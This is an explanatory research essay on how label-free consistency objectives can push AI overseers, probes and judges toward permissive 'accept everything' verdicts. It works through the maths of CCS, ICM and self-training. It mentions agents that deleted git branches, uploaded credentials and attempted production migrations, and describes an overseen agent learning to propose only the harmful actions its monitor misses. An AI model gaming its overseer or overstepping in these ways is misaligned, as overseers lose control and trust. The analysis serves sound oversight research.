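# How label-free consistency objectives for overseers can drift toward permissive defaults

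## What consistency objectives for overseers are, and what a permissive verdict is

In AI safety, an overseer is a model, probe or panel that gives verdicts on another system's outputs or actions. (A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations instead of its text.) The simplest verdict is "accept" or "reject", but it can also be a score or a preference between two answers. Developers use overseers to grade benchmark answers, to supply the reward while another model trains, and to check what an agent is about to do. In the "auto mode" of Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code, for example, a classifier decides whether to approve the agent's actions, in place of the user. Such a classifier has to catch actions like those in Anthropic's log of past incidents, in which agents deleted remote git branches after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's GitHub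 token to an internal compute cluster, and attempted migrations on a production database. According to Anthropic's August 2026 post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the classifier runs by default on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans.

An overseer normally learns from items that somebody has already labeled good or bad. When nobody can supply labels, developers can use a label-free objective, which is a training or selection target computed without correct answers for the items judged. A consistency objective is a label-free objective that rewards agreement across inputs, samples, logical relations, judges or debaters. Some verdicts may be easier to keep consistent than others, and "accept" may be one of them. An overseer has a permissive default if it tends to accept items when the evidence is inconclusive; in the extreme case, it accepts everything.

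### Why correct labels may be missing

Sometimes labelling is feasible, and the only obstacle is the time and tedium involved. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) puts the work of labelling five models' feedback on 366 faulty student programs at about 200 person-hours.

In other cases money does not help. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) counts legal decisions among the tasks without usable ground truth, partly because a court that jails a defendant never learns whether he would have reoffended. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) points out that even the best experts know only one narrow area. Such an expert may be able to rule out one wrong option but cannot confirm the right one. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues,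 2026) describes "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which lack clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Its main example is the assessment that a new AI system is safe to deploy. The evidence for that assessment comes from proxies such as honesty tests, and an over-optimistic answer could cause harm before anyone found the mistake.

Human labels can also be less accurate than those a model could produce. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, asked five annotators which of two blog posts a man had written. The annotators' labels were perfectly consistent but correct on 60% of the test pairs, where guessing gives 50%. A language model with access to correct labels reached 80%.

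Agreement is a tempting substitute for checking verdicts against labels because correct verdicts never contradict each other. If two verdicts do, at least one must be wrong. But verdicts can also agree and still be wrong, as the blog-post annotators show.

### What can agree with what

The simplest consistency check is to repeat the same judgement. For example, a developer might run the overseer five times on the record of a branch deletion and count how often it returns "accept". *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) uses the term "test–retest reliability" for a judge's agreement with itself across independent re-evaluations of the same items.

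A related check rewords the input. If a second description of the branch deletion reports the same facts in other words, the verdict should not change. *Jagged Judges* (2026) tests a more extreme change by appending a random 64-character string to the judge's instructions. It also presents two opposing arguments in both orders.

Logically related questions give a richer set of constraints. An overseer that accepts "the user authorised this upload" should not also accept "the user did not authorise this upload". Contrast-consistent search, a method for finding probes without labels, uses this constraint between a statement and its negation. In an example from Fluri and colleagues, a forecaster that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. Some relations require the answer to change. *The Art of Interrogation*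 (Uscidda, Tintore Gazulla and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of mirroring a photograph, which must flip the answer to "is the boy to the left of the cat?" An overseer that accepts everything passes any check that requires its answer to stay the same, but fails checks that require it to change.

The agreement can also be between systems, as when several models judge the same upload and each earns a reward for matching the others. Such agreement is informative in some settings. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) reports that on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, a checker of the same size from a different model family detected errors as well as a much stronger model did. Two models might also debate whether the user really asked for the deletion, and the verdict they converge on would be the training signal. Debate is a method of scalable oversight, which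 *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes as seeking a reliable reward where human supervision is scarce or less capable than the system it supervises.

### Training, selecting data and testing

How a consistency objective can affect an overseer depends on where developers apply it. In training, agreement is itself the reward. Uscidda and colleagues reward a model whenever its two answers stand in the required relation, and on four spatial tasks this came close to training on true labels. Their model is not an overseer, because it answers questions and does not judge anyone else's answers. The same is true of the models in most work on majority-vote reward, where a model is rewarded for giving the most common answer among its own samples. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) describes when label-free training works as an unsettled question. It lists failures from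 earlier studies, including collapse, reinforcement of what the model already preferred, and loss of the correct answer when the consensus is wrong.

In data selection, agreement determines which labels the overseer learns from. A developer can fine-tune only on the answers where a model's samples agree. Wen and colleagues instead search for a whole set of labels in which the model can predict each one from the others. They note that giving every item the same label can inflate the predictability score, so they add logical rules to prevent this. *JURY-RL* (2026) uses votes only to select a candidate answer, and a formal proof checker determines whether that answer earns the reward. This kind of check is an external anchor, meaning that its result does not depend on the overseer's own judgment.

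Testing an overseer for consistency does not change it, so a test cannot cause drift. Fluri and colleagues describe the general method, which is to find inputs whose relation P guarantees that the correct answers satisfy some relation Q, then look for outputs that violate Q. A violation proves that at least one output is wrong, though not which one. Finding no violations does not show that any output is correct, so a test can miss drift. A developer who uses the test to pick the most consistent of ten candidate overseers has made it a selection target.

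So far, no one seems to have trained an overseer on agreement alone and then counted the bad items it accepts. The evidence has to come from related cases, such as probes, answer-generating models and human raters.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions and 20 of them are harmful, so the base rate (the share of bad items in the set) is 2%. One overseer accepts everything. Another catches 80% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones, and its errors are independent from run to run.

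Such overseers differ in their false acceptance rate and their discrimination. The false acceptance rate is the share of bad items that the overseer accepts. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for misbehaviour monitors, calls it the miss rate, and many papers call it the false positive rate. Discrimination is the acceptance rate on good items minus the acceptance rate on bad items. This equals Youden's J, a statistic from diagnostic testing that *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends for choosing judges.

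| Overseer | Agreement with itself | Accuracy | False acceptance rate | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100% | 98% | 100% (20 of 20) | 0 |
| Catches 80%, wrongly flags 5% | about 90% | 94.7% | 20% (4 of 20) | 75 points |
| Rejects everything | 100% | 2% | 0% (0 of 20) | 0 |

The imperfect overseer judges 16 harmful and 931 harmless actions correctly, for an accuracy of 94.7%. Two of its runs agree on a harmful action with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and on a harmless one with probability 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905. Since 2% of actions are harmful and 98% are harmless, its overall agreement rate is 0.9005. The overseer that catches nothing therefore scores higher on both agreement and accuracy.

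Accuracy misleads in practice too. Collot and colleagues compare two judges on a set in which 8.3% of responses are violations. The first judge finds 57% of the violations and the second finds 76%. The first has the higher accuracy (0.90 against 0.85), but the second has the higher J (0.61 against 0.49). Collot and colleagues also show that when a developer compares two models, the difference in violation rates that a judge reports equals the true difference multiplied by J. If J is zero, a safe model and a dangerous one get the same reported violation rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the limiting case, a judge that labels every response correct and so returns a score of 100% whatever the true accuracy.

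Agreement is useful in the example only if the overseer's errors are independent. In that case, a majority vote over three runs of the imperfect overseer would catch 89.6% of harmful actions and flag only 0.7% of harmless ones, so training it towards its own majority would improve it. If instead it missed the same four harmful actions and flagged the same 49 harmless ones every time, it would agree with itself perfectly but be no more accurate than before. Self-agreement measures noise, so an overseer can score well on it and still make many errors. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), two small judge models scored 300 responses three times each. The judges repeated their scores exactly on 97.3% and 92.3% of the responses, yet their scores had correlations of only 0.275 and 0.340 with the average of nine human raters.

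### Three failures that agreement can hide

A constant verdict is the same verdict on every item. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares a judge that gives one to a thermometer welded to a fixed reading. Its verdict stays the same whether the detail that changes is irrelevant or relevant. With labels, this failure is immediately visible, because the judge's discrimination is exactly zero.

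An overseer can also give varied, stable verdicts about the wrong property. Norman and colleagues found that two of 21 judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had test–retest reliability above 0.95 but strongly favored an answer because of its position in the prompt. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) used label-free methods to judge whether political statements were factually correct, and most of the verdicts followed the statements' political leaning. Measuring discrimination is a less dependable way to detect the problem here, because discrimination can look adequate while the wrong property correlates with the right one, and that correlation may also hold in the test set.

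In a different kind of failure, the overseer attends to the right property and separates good from bad reasonably well, but is confidently wrong on certain items every time. The imperfect overseer with four fixed misses is an example. These errors don't show up in an average unless someone has labelled items of that kind. Canavan and colleagues found a related weakness in mixed data, where the methods they tested were about as confident on political value claims, which have no correct answer, as on mathematics. They warn that without labels, an inadequate method may show no sign of trouble until it fails catastrophically.

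### Where leniency would have to come from

Counting matches does not by itself favour acceptance. If every "accept" in a set of verdicts became "reject" and vice versa, the same pairs would match, so a score that only counts matches would not change. This is why "reject everything" also reaches 100% in the table. If consistency training makes overseers lenient, something else must push them towards acceptance, and there are three main candidates.

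The first is a shortage of harmful actions. Suppose the imperfect overseer adopts a more lenient threshold and catches only half of the harmful actions while flagging 1% of the harmless ones. Its self-agreement rises from 90% to 97%, but the number of harmful actions it accepts rises from four to ten. A stricter threshold that catches 95% and flags 20% lowers self-agreement to 68%, although discrimination stays at 75 points. Harmless actions make up 98% of the set, so the score depends mostly on how consistently the overseer judges them. With 980 harmful actions and 20 harmless ones, the strict threshold would score 90% and the lenient one 51%. In safety work, the mix that favors the lenient threshold is more likely because, as Canavan and colleagues observe, many applications look for rare failures among mostly safe examples.

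An initial lean toward acceptance could also cause this drift, if training then amplifies whatever the overseer already prefers. Such a lean is well documented. Jain and colleagues had 14 language models validate feedback on student programs. Most accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. High overall accuracy hid this problem because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. The newest of these models date from 2025, and the task is narrow. *MCJudgeBench* (2026), which tests judges on instructions with several constraints, finds that its representative judges are still better at recognising a satisfied constraint than a violated one, and worst at recognising partial compliance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning is more balanced than the smaller models. Tiwari's two judges overrated responses by 23 and 9.5 points on a 100-point scale.

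The remaining candidate is the model being overseen. If it trains against the overseer's approval, it can learn what the overseer passes. Bowkis and colleagues argue that optimising AI-written research for human reviewers' approval concentrates the remaining errors among those the reviewers are least likely to catch. They do not test this experimentally, but the argument applies to any overseer whose misses are systematic. If the agent in the example stopped proposing the 16 harmful actions that the overseer reliably flags and kept proposing the four that it reliably passes, the false acceptance rate would rise from 20% to 100% even though the overseer had not changed.

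## Theory: which objectives a constant verdict satisfies

Correct verdicts usually achieve the best possible score on a label-free objective, but other verdicts may too. If accepting everything also achieves the best score, the objective cannot steer an overseer away from it, and only the starting point, the form of the overseer or the data can.

### Invariance, confidence and balance

Researchers in semi-supervised learning, where a model trains on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones, have used consistency objectives since before language-model overseers existed. One such objective is an invariance penalty, the average of (p(x) − p(x′))², where p(x) is the probability of "accept" that an overseer gives to action x, and x′ is a rewording of the same action. The penalty is zero for a perfect overseer, but it is also zero for one that gives every action the same probability, whether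 that is 0, 0.37 or 1.

Entropy minimisation adds a reward for confidence. The entropy of a verdict, H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and zero at p = 0 or p = 1. Adding this entropy to the invariance penalty makes a constant verdict of 0.37 a bad solution, but "accept everything" and "reject everything" still score perfectly.

In semi-supervised learning, the labelled examples exclude these solutions. The usual loss on a labelled example is −ln of the probability that the model assigned to the correct label, so an overseer that assigns probability 1 to "safe" for a known harmful action has an infinite loss. The average loss of a constant verdict depends on the mix of labels. If half of the labelled actions are harmful, the best constant probability of "safe" is p = 0.5, with an average loss of 0.69. If 2% are harmful, the best constant is p = 0.98, with an average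 loss of 0.10. If none are harmful, p = 1, which accepts every action, fits the labels perfectly.

A developer without labels can add a balance term, which rewards variety among the verdicts. A common version is the mutual information between items and verdicts, which equals the entropy of the average verdict minus the average entropy of the individual verdicts. Any constant verdict scores zero because the two entropies are equal. The score reaches its maximum of 1 bit when every verdict is certain and exactly half are "accept".

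That maximum is the right target only if half of the items are bad. In the earlier example of 1,000 actions, of which 20 are harmful, perfect verdicts score 0.14 bits and any confident even split scores 1 bit. An overseer that maximises the term rejects 500 actions, at least 480 of them harmless. If its split is unrelated to harm, it also accepts about ten of the 20 harmful ones. Burns, Ye and colleagues balanced a baseline in a similar way in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), moving its threshold until half of its answers were positive. This raised accuracy by about 5% on average, but they had also balanced the labels in their datasets.

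A developer who knows the base rate can set the target rejection rate to 2% instead of 50%. The overseer must then reject 20 of 1,000 actions, but it can meet the target by rejecting any 20. The base rate depends on the correct labels, so someone has to estimate it using information from outside the objective.

Relations that require the verdict to change exclude every constant verdict. For example, the verdict should change when an edit makes a harmless branch deletion target a shared branch instead of the engineer's own. But an overseer that gets every verdict backwards still passes. The person making the edits also has to know which changes matter, so this objective uses some information about correct verdicts.

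### A statement and its negation

Contrast-consistent search (CCS), the method that Burns and colleagues introduced, uses pairs that differ only in the answer. The developer writes each question twice, for example "Is this deletion safe? Yes" and "Is this deletion safe? No". A language model reads both versions, and a probe on its activations outputs p(x⁺), the probability that the "yes" version is true, and p(x⁻), the probability that the "no" version is true. The loss for the pair is

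(p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻)))² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe that outputs 0.5 for everything meets this condition, so Burns and colleagues added the second term, which is zero only when the probe assigns a probability of zero to at least one version. The first term is still needed because, without it, a probe could assign zero to both versions. The probe's verdict is the average of p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), with anything above 0.5 counting as "yes".

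| Probe's output on every pair | p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Both slightly unlikely | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Both statements true | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Both statements false | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| "Yes" to every question | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "No" to every question | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

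A probe that agrees with every statement has the highest loss in the table, but one that answers "yes" to every question has zero loss. The second probe accepts everything if the question is "is this safe?" and rejects everything if it is "is this harmful?" Its loss is the same in both cases, so negation consistency allows a permissive default without favouring it.

The loss has a small tilt towards "false". In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) point out that if a probe must give the same output for all statements, the best value is 0.4. They remove the tilt by taking the minimum over p(x⁺), p(x⁻), 1 − p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻). The tilt does not make an overseer stricter or more lenient, because an output of 0.4 on both versions gives a verdict of exactly 0.5, the average of p(x⁺) = 0.4 and 1 − p(x⁻) = 0.6.

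The loss also doesn't determine which side of the probe means "yes". Burns and colleagues measured accuracy both ways and reported the higher figure, though they also described a way to identify the "yes" side without labels, using conjunctions of statements. If the wrong side were chosen, the imperfect overseer from the earlier example would accept 80% of the harmful actions and only 5% of the harmless ones.

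### Subtracting the mean

Burns and colleagues anticipated the "yes to everything" solution. The most obvious difference between the two versions of a question is that one ends in "yes" and the other in "no", and a probe that detected only this difference would have zero loss. Before training, they therefore subtract the average activation over all "yes" versions from each "yes" version's activation, and do the same for the "no" versions.

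For a linear probe, this subtraction rules out a constant verdict on the training set. *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (Fry, Fallows and colleagues, 2023) shows that the verdict depends only on the sign of θ·(φ⁺ − φ⁻), where φ⁺ and φ⁻ are the activations for the two versions and θ is the probe's weight vector. After the subtraction, the differences φ⁺ − φ⁻ average to zero over the training set, and so do their projections onto θ. The projections therefore cannot be all positive or all negative. The split can still be uneven, since 980 projections of +1 and 20 of −49 also average to zero.

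This argument applies only to the items whose mean the developer subtracted. If the developer reuses the training means on new actions, the probe may still accept all of them. Recomputing the means for each new batch forces the probe to reject at least one action per batch, barring exact ties, even if every action is harmless. Recomputing also doesn't work for a monitor that judges one action at a time, because subtracting an activation from itself leaves zero.

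The subtraction can also remove the information the probe is supposed to find. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) breaks the difference between the two versions into parts. One part reflects the words "yes" and "no" and is the same for every question. Another reflects truth, with a positive sign when "yes" is correct and a negative sign when "no" is. In the paper's derivation, the signs are evenly mixed, so the truth part averages to zero and survives the subtraction.

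The same algebra works for other mixtures. Give the truth part a size of 1, and let q be the share of training actions that are safe. The average then contains 2q − 1 units of truth. Subtracting it leaves 2(1 − q) units on each safe action and −2q on each harmful one:

| Share of safe actions | Truth left on a safe action | Truth left on a harmful action | Variance of the truth part |
|---|---|---|---|
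| 50% | +1 | −1 | 1 |
| 98% | +0.04 | −1.96 | 0.078 |
| 100% | 0 | no such actions | 0 |

If every training action is safe, the truth feature is constant, like the word "yes", so the subtraction removes both. At 98% safe, the truth feature remains but is much harder to find. Laurito and colleagues show that directions along which the differences vary strongly tend to have a low CCS loss. The variance is higher when the projections are large, which corresponds to confidence, and when the two versions fall on opposite sides, which corresponds to consistency. At 98% safe, a competing feature that splits the data evenly has as much variance as truth even if it is only 28% as strong (0.28² ≈ 0.078). But variance is only a guide to what CCS learns. Fry and colleagues argue that the loss also tends to be lower along directions where the midpoints of the pairs stay close to zero.

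A probe trained on mostly safe actions may therefore sort them by something irrelevant, such as whether the command is in Python or shell script. If about half of the actions fall on each side, it accepts about half of the harmful actions and rejects about half of the harmless ones. This overseer is useless but not lenient. A developer would quickly notice hundreds of rejected harmless actions, but would see no such sign with an overseer that accepts everything.

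Such irrelevant features should cancel out, because the command is in the same language in both versions of the question. Laurito and colleagues explain that they can return if the model also represents combinations of features, such as "exactly one of 'the answer is yes' and 'the command is in Python' holds". Their remedy is to group similar pairs and subtract the mean within each group. But when harm is rare, smaller groups are more likely to contain only safe actions, and in those groups subtracting the mean removes the truth signal entirely. If 2% of actions are harmful and they are spread at random, a group of 50 has a 36% chance of containing none.

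### Why any yes-or-no feature satisfies the loss

Burns and colleagues chose negation consistency because they expected few features of a language model other than truth to satisfy it. Farquhar and colleagues proved that the loss alone does not identify truth. Any rule h that assigns 1 or 0 to each question gives a probe with zero loss, defined by p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. The first term of the loss is (h − (1 − (1 − h)))² = 0. The second is min(h, 1 − h)² = 0, because either h or 1 − h is always zero. The probe's averaged verdict is h. For 1,000 actions there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ such rules, including the correct verdicts, "accept everything" and a separate coin flip for each action.

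Real probes never output exactly 0 or 1, so Farquhar and colleagues proved a second theorem for the corrected, symmetric loss. The proof starts with any probe and any target set of verdicts. Wherever the probe's verdict differs from the target, the proof replaces p(x⁺) with 1 − p(x⁺) and p(x⁻) with 1 − p(x⁻). The expression inside the first square only changes sign, and the second term includes both p and 1 − p, so the loss stays the same, but the verdicts now match the target. An imperfect probe that tracks truth therefore has a counterpart with the same loss for every other pattern of verdicts.

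These theorems show that such probes exist, but not that training finds them. Farquhar and colleagues note that a linear probe may be unable to express a given pattern. After mean subtraction, for example, it cannot answer "yes" to every training question. Which of the remaining patterns the probe learns depends on the prompt, the optimiser and the model. In their experiments, probes learned planted features, which shows that the problem also arises in practice.

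Adding more logical constraints may not solve the problem. Language models can represent what other people believe, and a person's beliefs can be as consistent as the truth. Farquhar and colleagues therefore expect methods with richer constraints to remain vulnerable. An overseer might, for example, represent what an easygoing reviewer would say about an action. Those verdicts would respect negation and conjunction and would vary between actions, so neither the loss nor the mean subtraction would exclude them. CCS seems more likely to produce leniency this way than through a constant "yes".

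One possible reply, which Farquhar and colleagues attribute to Burns, is that a model has only a few truth-like features, so people could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues disagree, because representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict internet text. The theorems do not establish how many such features models contain.

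### Predictability minus contradictions

Internal coherence maximization (ICM), the label-search method of Wen and colleagues, is partly a response to this problem. It scores a whole set of labels D by

U(D) = α × (mutual predictability) − (number of contradictions).

Mutual predictability is the sum of the log probabilities that a pretrained model assigns to each label when given all the others. Labeling each action by coin flip, which is perfect under the CCS loss, scores badly on mutual predictability because the other labels don't help predict the missing one. The weight α starts at 50, and Wen and colleagues sometimes lower it to 20 or 30 to speed up the search.

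A constant labelling scores well on mutual predictability, because a model given 999 actions labelled "safe" can easily predict the label of the thousandth. "All unsafe" is just as regular, but the pretrained model's predictions also depend on the actions themselves. If 980 of the 1,000 actions look harmless, "all safe" conflicts with how the actions look in at most 20 cases, while "all unsafe" conflicts in 980. Mutual predictability therefore favours "all safe" over "all unsafe" when bad actions are rare and the model can recognise most good ones. Only the contradiction count can rule out both labellings.

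Whether counting contradictions rules out a constant verdict depends on the consistency rule. For mathematics and factual questions, the rule is that two different answers to the same question cannot both be true. Labelling every answer "true" breaks this rule many times, but labelling every answer "false" never does, because two different answers can both be wrong.

The published algorithm does not rule out an all-false result. Its repair step runs only when a pair of labels breaks the rule, and it keeps the highest-scoring permitted combination for that pair. For two conflicting answers, the permitted combinations are true–false, false–true and false–false. The step can therefore change two "true" labels to "false", but it never runs on an all-false set, which has no contradictions to repair. The search begins with eight random labels, which makes an all-false start unlikely (1 in 256),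 but later steps can change those labels. The main obstacle to an all-false result is the pretrained model's judgement that some answers are right.

For comparisons, the logical rule is that "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" cannot both be true. Read literally, the rule allows both to be labeled false. In their worked example, however, Wen and colleagues treat it as requiring the two labels to differ, which rules out labeling every statement true or every statement false. When they removed the logical rule in an ablation, the search almost always collapsed to one label on a comparison task.

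If an overseer labels the claim "this solution is correct", an all-false result means that it rejects every solution, so the gap makes it too strict. The same kind of rule applies if it instead labels the claim "this step is the first mistake in the transcript", because two different steps cannot both be the first mistake. But an all-false result now means that the overseer finds no mistakes. Requiring exactly one step to be the first mistake would exclude that result, but it would be wrong for transcripts without mistakes.

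No rule can fix how many actions an overseer should label "safe", because any number of actions can be safe. Requiring "safe" and "not safe" to get opposite labels doesn't exclude a constant verdict, because an overseer that always labels "safe" true and "not safe" false satisfies both that rule and the CCS loss. Comparing actions ("A is safer than B") would exclude constant verdicts, but it only produces a ranking, and somebody still has to decide how far down the ranking an action counts as safe.

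### Coherence under a pretrained prior

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest theoretical case that agreement can lead to truth. It defines the coherence of a set of answers, one for each question, as the log probability that a model gives to the whole set, with each answer conditioned on the earlier ones. ICM's mutual predictability is closely related, but it conditions each answer on all the others.

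In their example, 30% of people use mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. The other 70% are split equally among four combinations of other sauces, 17.5% each. Mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries each reach 35%, so mayonnaise is not the most popular sauce for either food, but mayonnaise on both is the most coherent pair of answers. A search for coherence can therefore override the most probable answer to each separate question. This helps if the separate answers contain errors that the overall pattern can correct, and hurts if the pattern is wrong.

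Coherence also measures how briefly one can describe a set of answers, since a set with probability P takes about −log₂ P bits to encode. Constant verdicts have very short descriptions. In the example of 1,000 actions, suppose that the model initially assigns equal probability to every base rate. Before the model processes the actions themselves, encoding "all safe" takes about 10 bits. Encoding the correct verdicts takes about 148 bits, because the description must also specify which 20 actions are harmful.

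The content of the 20 harmful actions has to supply the missing 138 bits, or 6.9 bits per action, which is evidence of harm at odds of about 120 to 1. If the other 19 already have the right label, evidence at odds of 49 to 1 is enough for the twentieth. When the odds for each action are between 49 to 1 and 120 to 1, changing any single correct label makes the set less coherent, but changing all 20 to "safe" makes it more coherent. An exhaustive search for the most coherent set would then accept every action, despite strong evidence against each harmful one. These thresholds depend on the model's starting assumptions, and a model that started with an expected harm rate of about 2% would need less evidence.

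Qiu and colleagues also observed a tendency towards uniformity in an answer-generating model. They had Claude 3.5 Haiku answer 12 scientific and four emotional questions, then repeatedly regenerated each answer in light of the others. Over 2,048 rounds, the scientific answers took on the style of the emotional ones, although most of the questions were scientific. They describe the set-up as lightly cherry-picked, and the experiment measured style, not accuracy.

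Their positive results rely on N labelled examples as well as coherence. The method chooses the set of answers that maximises accuracy on those examples minus a penalty for description length. The penalty is √((−2 log₂ P + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N), where P is the probability of the set under a chosen prior and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. Accepting everything therefore loses accuracy if the labelled examples include harmful actions, and the penalty discourages sets of answers that fit the labels by accident.

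Theorem 5.5 concerns the choice of prior. It gives a lower bound on accuracy, and the bound is highest when the prior is as close as possible to the distribution that generates the correct answers, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Qiu and colleagues argue that a pretrained language model is the best available approximation. (The entropy term in the published formula has the wrong sign, judging by the proof's own definitions, but this does not change which prior is best.)

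The theorem also assumes that δ is so small that log₂(1/δ) is much larger than the expected description length. If the prior gives each correct verdict a probability of 99%, all 1,000 verdicts take 14.5 bits, so δ must be far below 1 in 23,000. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that maximising a lower bound is weaker than being the best method, and that the bound describes the worst case. They did not compare coherence with other penalties experimentally.

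Another difficulty for an overseer is that the theory concerns accuracy. In the worked example, "accept everything" is already 98% accurate, so a guarantee has to exceed 98% to exclude it. A related result by Qiu and colleagues, which allows an ordinary δ, guarantees accuracy of at least 1 − √((2G + 2 log₂(1/δ)) / N), where G is twice the description length of the correct answers plus log₂ e. With the same prior, 1,000 labels and δ = 5%, the guarantee is about 74%. Reaching 98% would take about 174,000 labels. Actual accuracy may be much higher than the bound, but the bound does not rule out a permissive default when harm is this rare.

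The result is only a conjecture when there are no labels beyond those that shaped the prior. Qiu and colleagues prove that the coherence of new answers under a trained prior, plus a fixed term, equals the coherence of the new and old answers together. Maximising coherence alone therefore also rewards new answers that fit what the model learned in training. They conjecture that maximising coherence alone becomes equivalent to the objective with labels if the number of unlabelled questions is chosen correctly. Their argument assumes, without a general proof, that training loss is roughly proportional to the number of errors and that averages converge as the number of questions grows.

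They also note that the loss of accuracy can be arbitrarily large if the unlabelled questions come from a niche that the training data hardly covers. New kinds of agent actions could be such a niche. They respond to the objection that coherence might lead to a consistent falsehood by saying that the truth needs to be more coherent than the average set of answers drawn from the prior. That condition is too weak for a search that keeps only the most coherent set, because the correct verdicts could be more coherent than average but less coherent than "accept everything".

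## Theory: how self-training amplifies an initial lean

If an overseer trains on its own verdicts, its starting verdicts largely determine which of the many perfect-scoring sets it ends up with.

### Errors that become labels

Researchers first studied this problem in image classification. In pseudo-labelling, a form of semi-supervised learning, a classifier predicts labels for unlabelled images and then trains on its predictions as if they were correct. When a prediction is wrong, training on it makes the classifier more confident in the error and harder to correct later. *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Arazo, Ortego et al., 2019) examines this effect, which it calls "confirmation bias".

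With 500 labelled images from CIFAR-10, a dataset of ten equally common classes, plain pseudo-labelling had an error rate of 52%. The error rate fell to 14% after two changes. Every training batch of 100 included at least 16 labelled images, and the classifier trained on blends of two images and their labels, which makes it less confident.

Arazo and colleagues also used rewards for confidence and balance like those in the previous section. They needed the balance reward because a network whose early predictions are mostly wrong tends to put every image in the same class. With a weight of 2 on confidence and 0.1 on balance, the error rate was 84%, close to the 90% that always choosing the same class would give. Raising the balance weight to 2 lowered the error rate to 23%. But this balance reward, too, assumes that all classes are equally common.

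A classifier can favour some classes even when its training data is balanced. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Debiased Learning from Naturally Imbalanced Pseudo-Labels*, studied FixMatch, which uses a classifier's confident predictions on slightly altered images as "pseudo-labels" and trains the classifier to predict the same labels for heavily altered copies. The labelled and unlabelled sets both had equal numbers of each class, yet the pseudo-labels were heavily skewed. For example, the classifier often labelled ships as planes. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the skew to classes that look alike, and argue that training on skewed labels reinforces it. Keeping only the most confident predictions can make the skew worse.

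Self-training tends to do poorly on classes that are rare in the labelled data. *Imbalanced Semi-supervised Learning with Bias Adaptive Classifier* (2022) tested FixMatch on labelled data in which the most common class had 100 times as many images as the rarest. FixMatch recognised most images of the common classes but few of the rare ones. Even when the unlabelled data had the opposite mix, it assigned most images from the two classes with the fewest labels to the two classes with the most. The lean therefore seems to have come from what the classifier learned first, and plenty of unlabelled examples did not remove it.

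One remedy is to keep more pseudo-labels from neglected classes. *Class-Adaptive Self-Training for Relation Extraction with Incompletely Annotated Training Data* (2023), which concerns finding relations between entities in text, keeps each class's pseudo-labels with probability [P(1 − R)]^β. Here P is the share of the model's predictions of that class that are correct, R is the share of the class's true examples that the model finds, and β sets how strongly the probability depends on P and R. Under this rule, an overseer that seldom rejects but is usually right when it does would keep most of its "reject" labels. Measuring P and R requires a labelled development set, so this remedy is an external anchor.

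### One round of majority voting

Language-model training often uses a majority vote as the pseudo-label. The majority-vote reward is 1 if a sampled answer matches the most common one and 0 otherwise. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) works out how this reward changes the model's probabilities.

Suppose the model currently gives the majority answer with probability p₀. Training looks for a new probability p that maximises

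p − β[p ln(p/p₀) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − p₀))].

The first term is the expected reward. The expression in brackets is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new probabilities are from the old ones, and β sets how heavily training penalises that distance. At the maximum the derivative is zero, which gives

ln(p/(1 − p)) = ln(p₀/(1 − p₀)) + 1/β.

One completed step therefore multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β), whether or not that answer is correct. With β = 1, the factor is about 2.72. An answer that starts at probability 0.60 has odds of 1.5, which rise to 4.1, 11.1 and 30.1 over three steps, so its probability rises to 0.80, 0.92 and 0.97.

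In practice, He and colleagues make one gradient update per round, which covers only part of the distance to that round's optimum. Their calculation also resets the KL penalty each round by measuring it from the current model. If the penalty were always measured from the original model, the odds could grow by at most a factor of e^(1/β) in total. With β = 1, the answer that starts at 0.60 would stop at 0.80.

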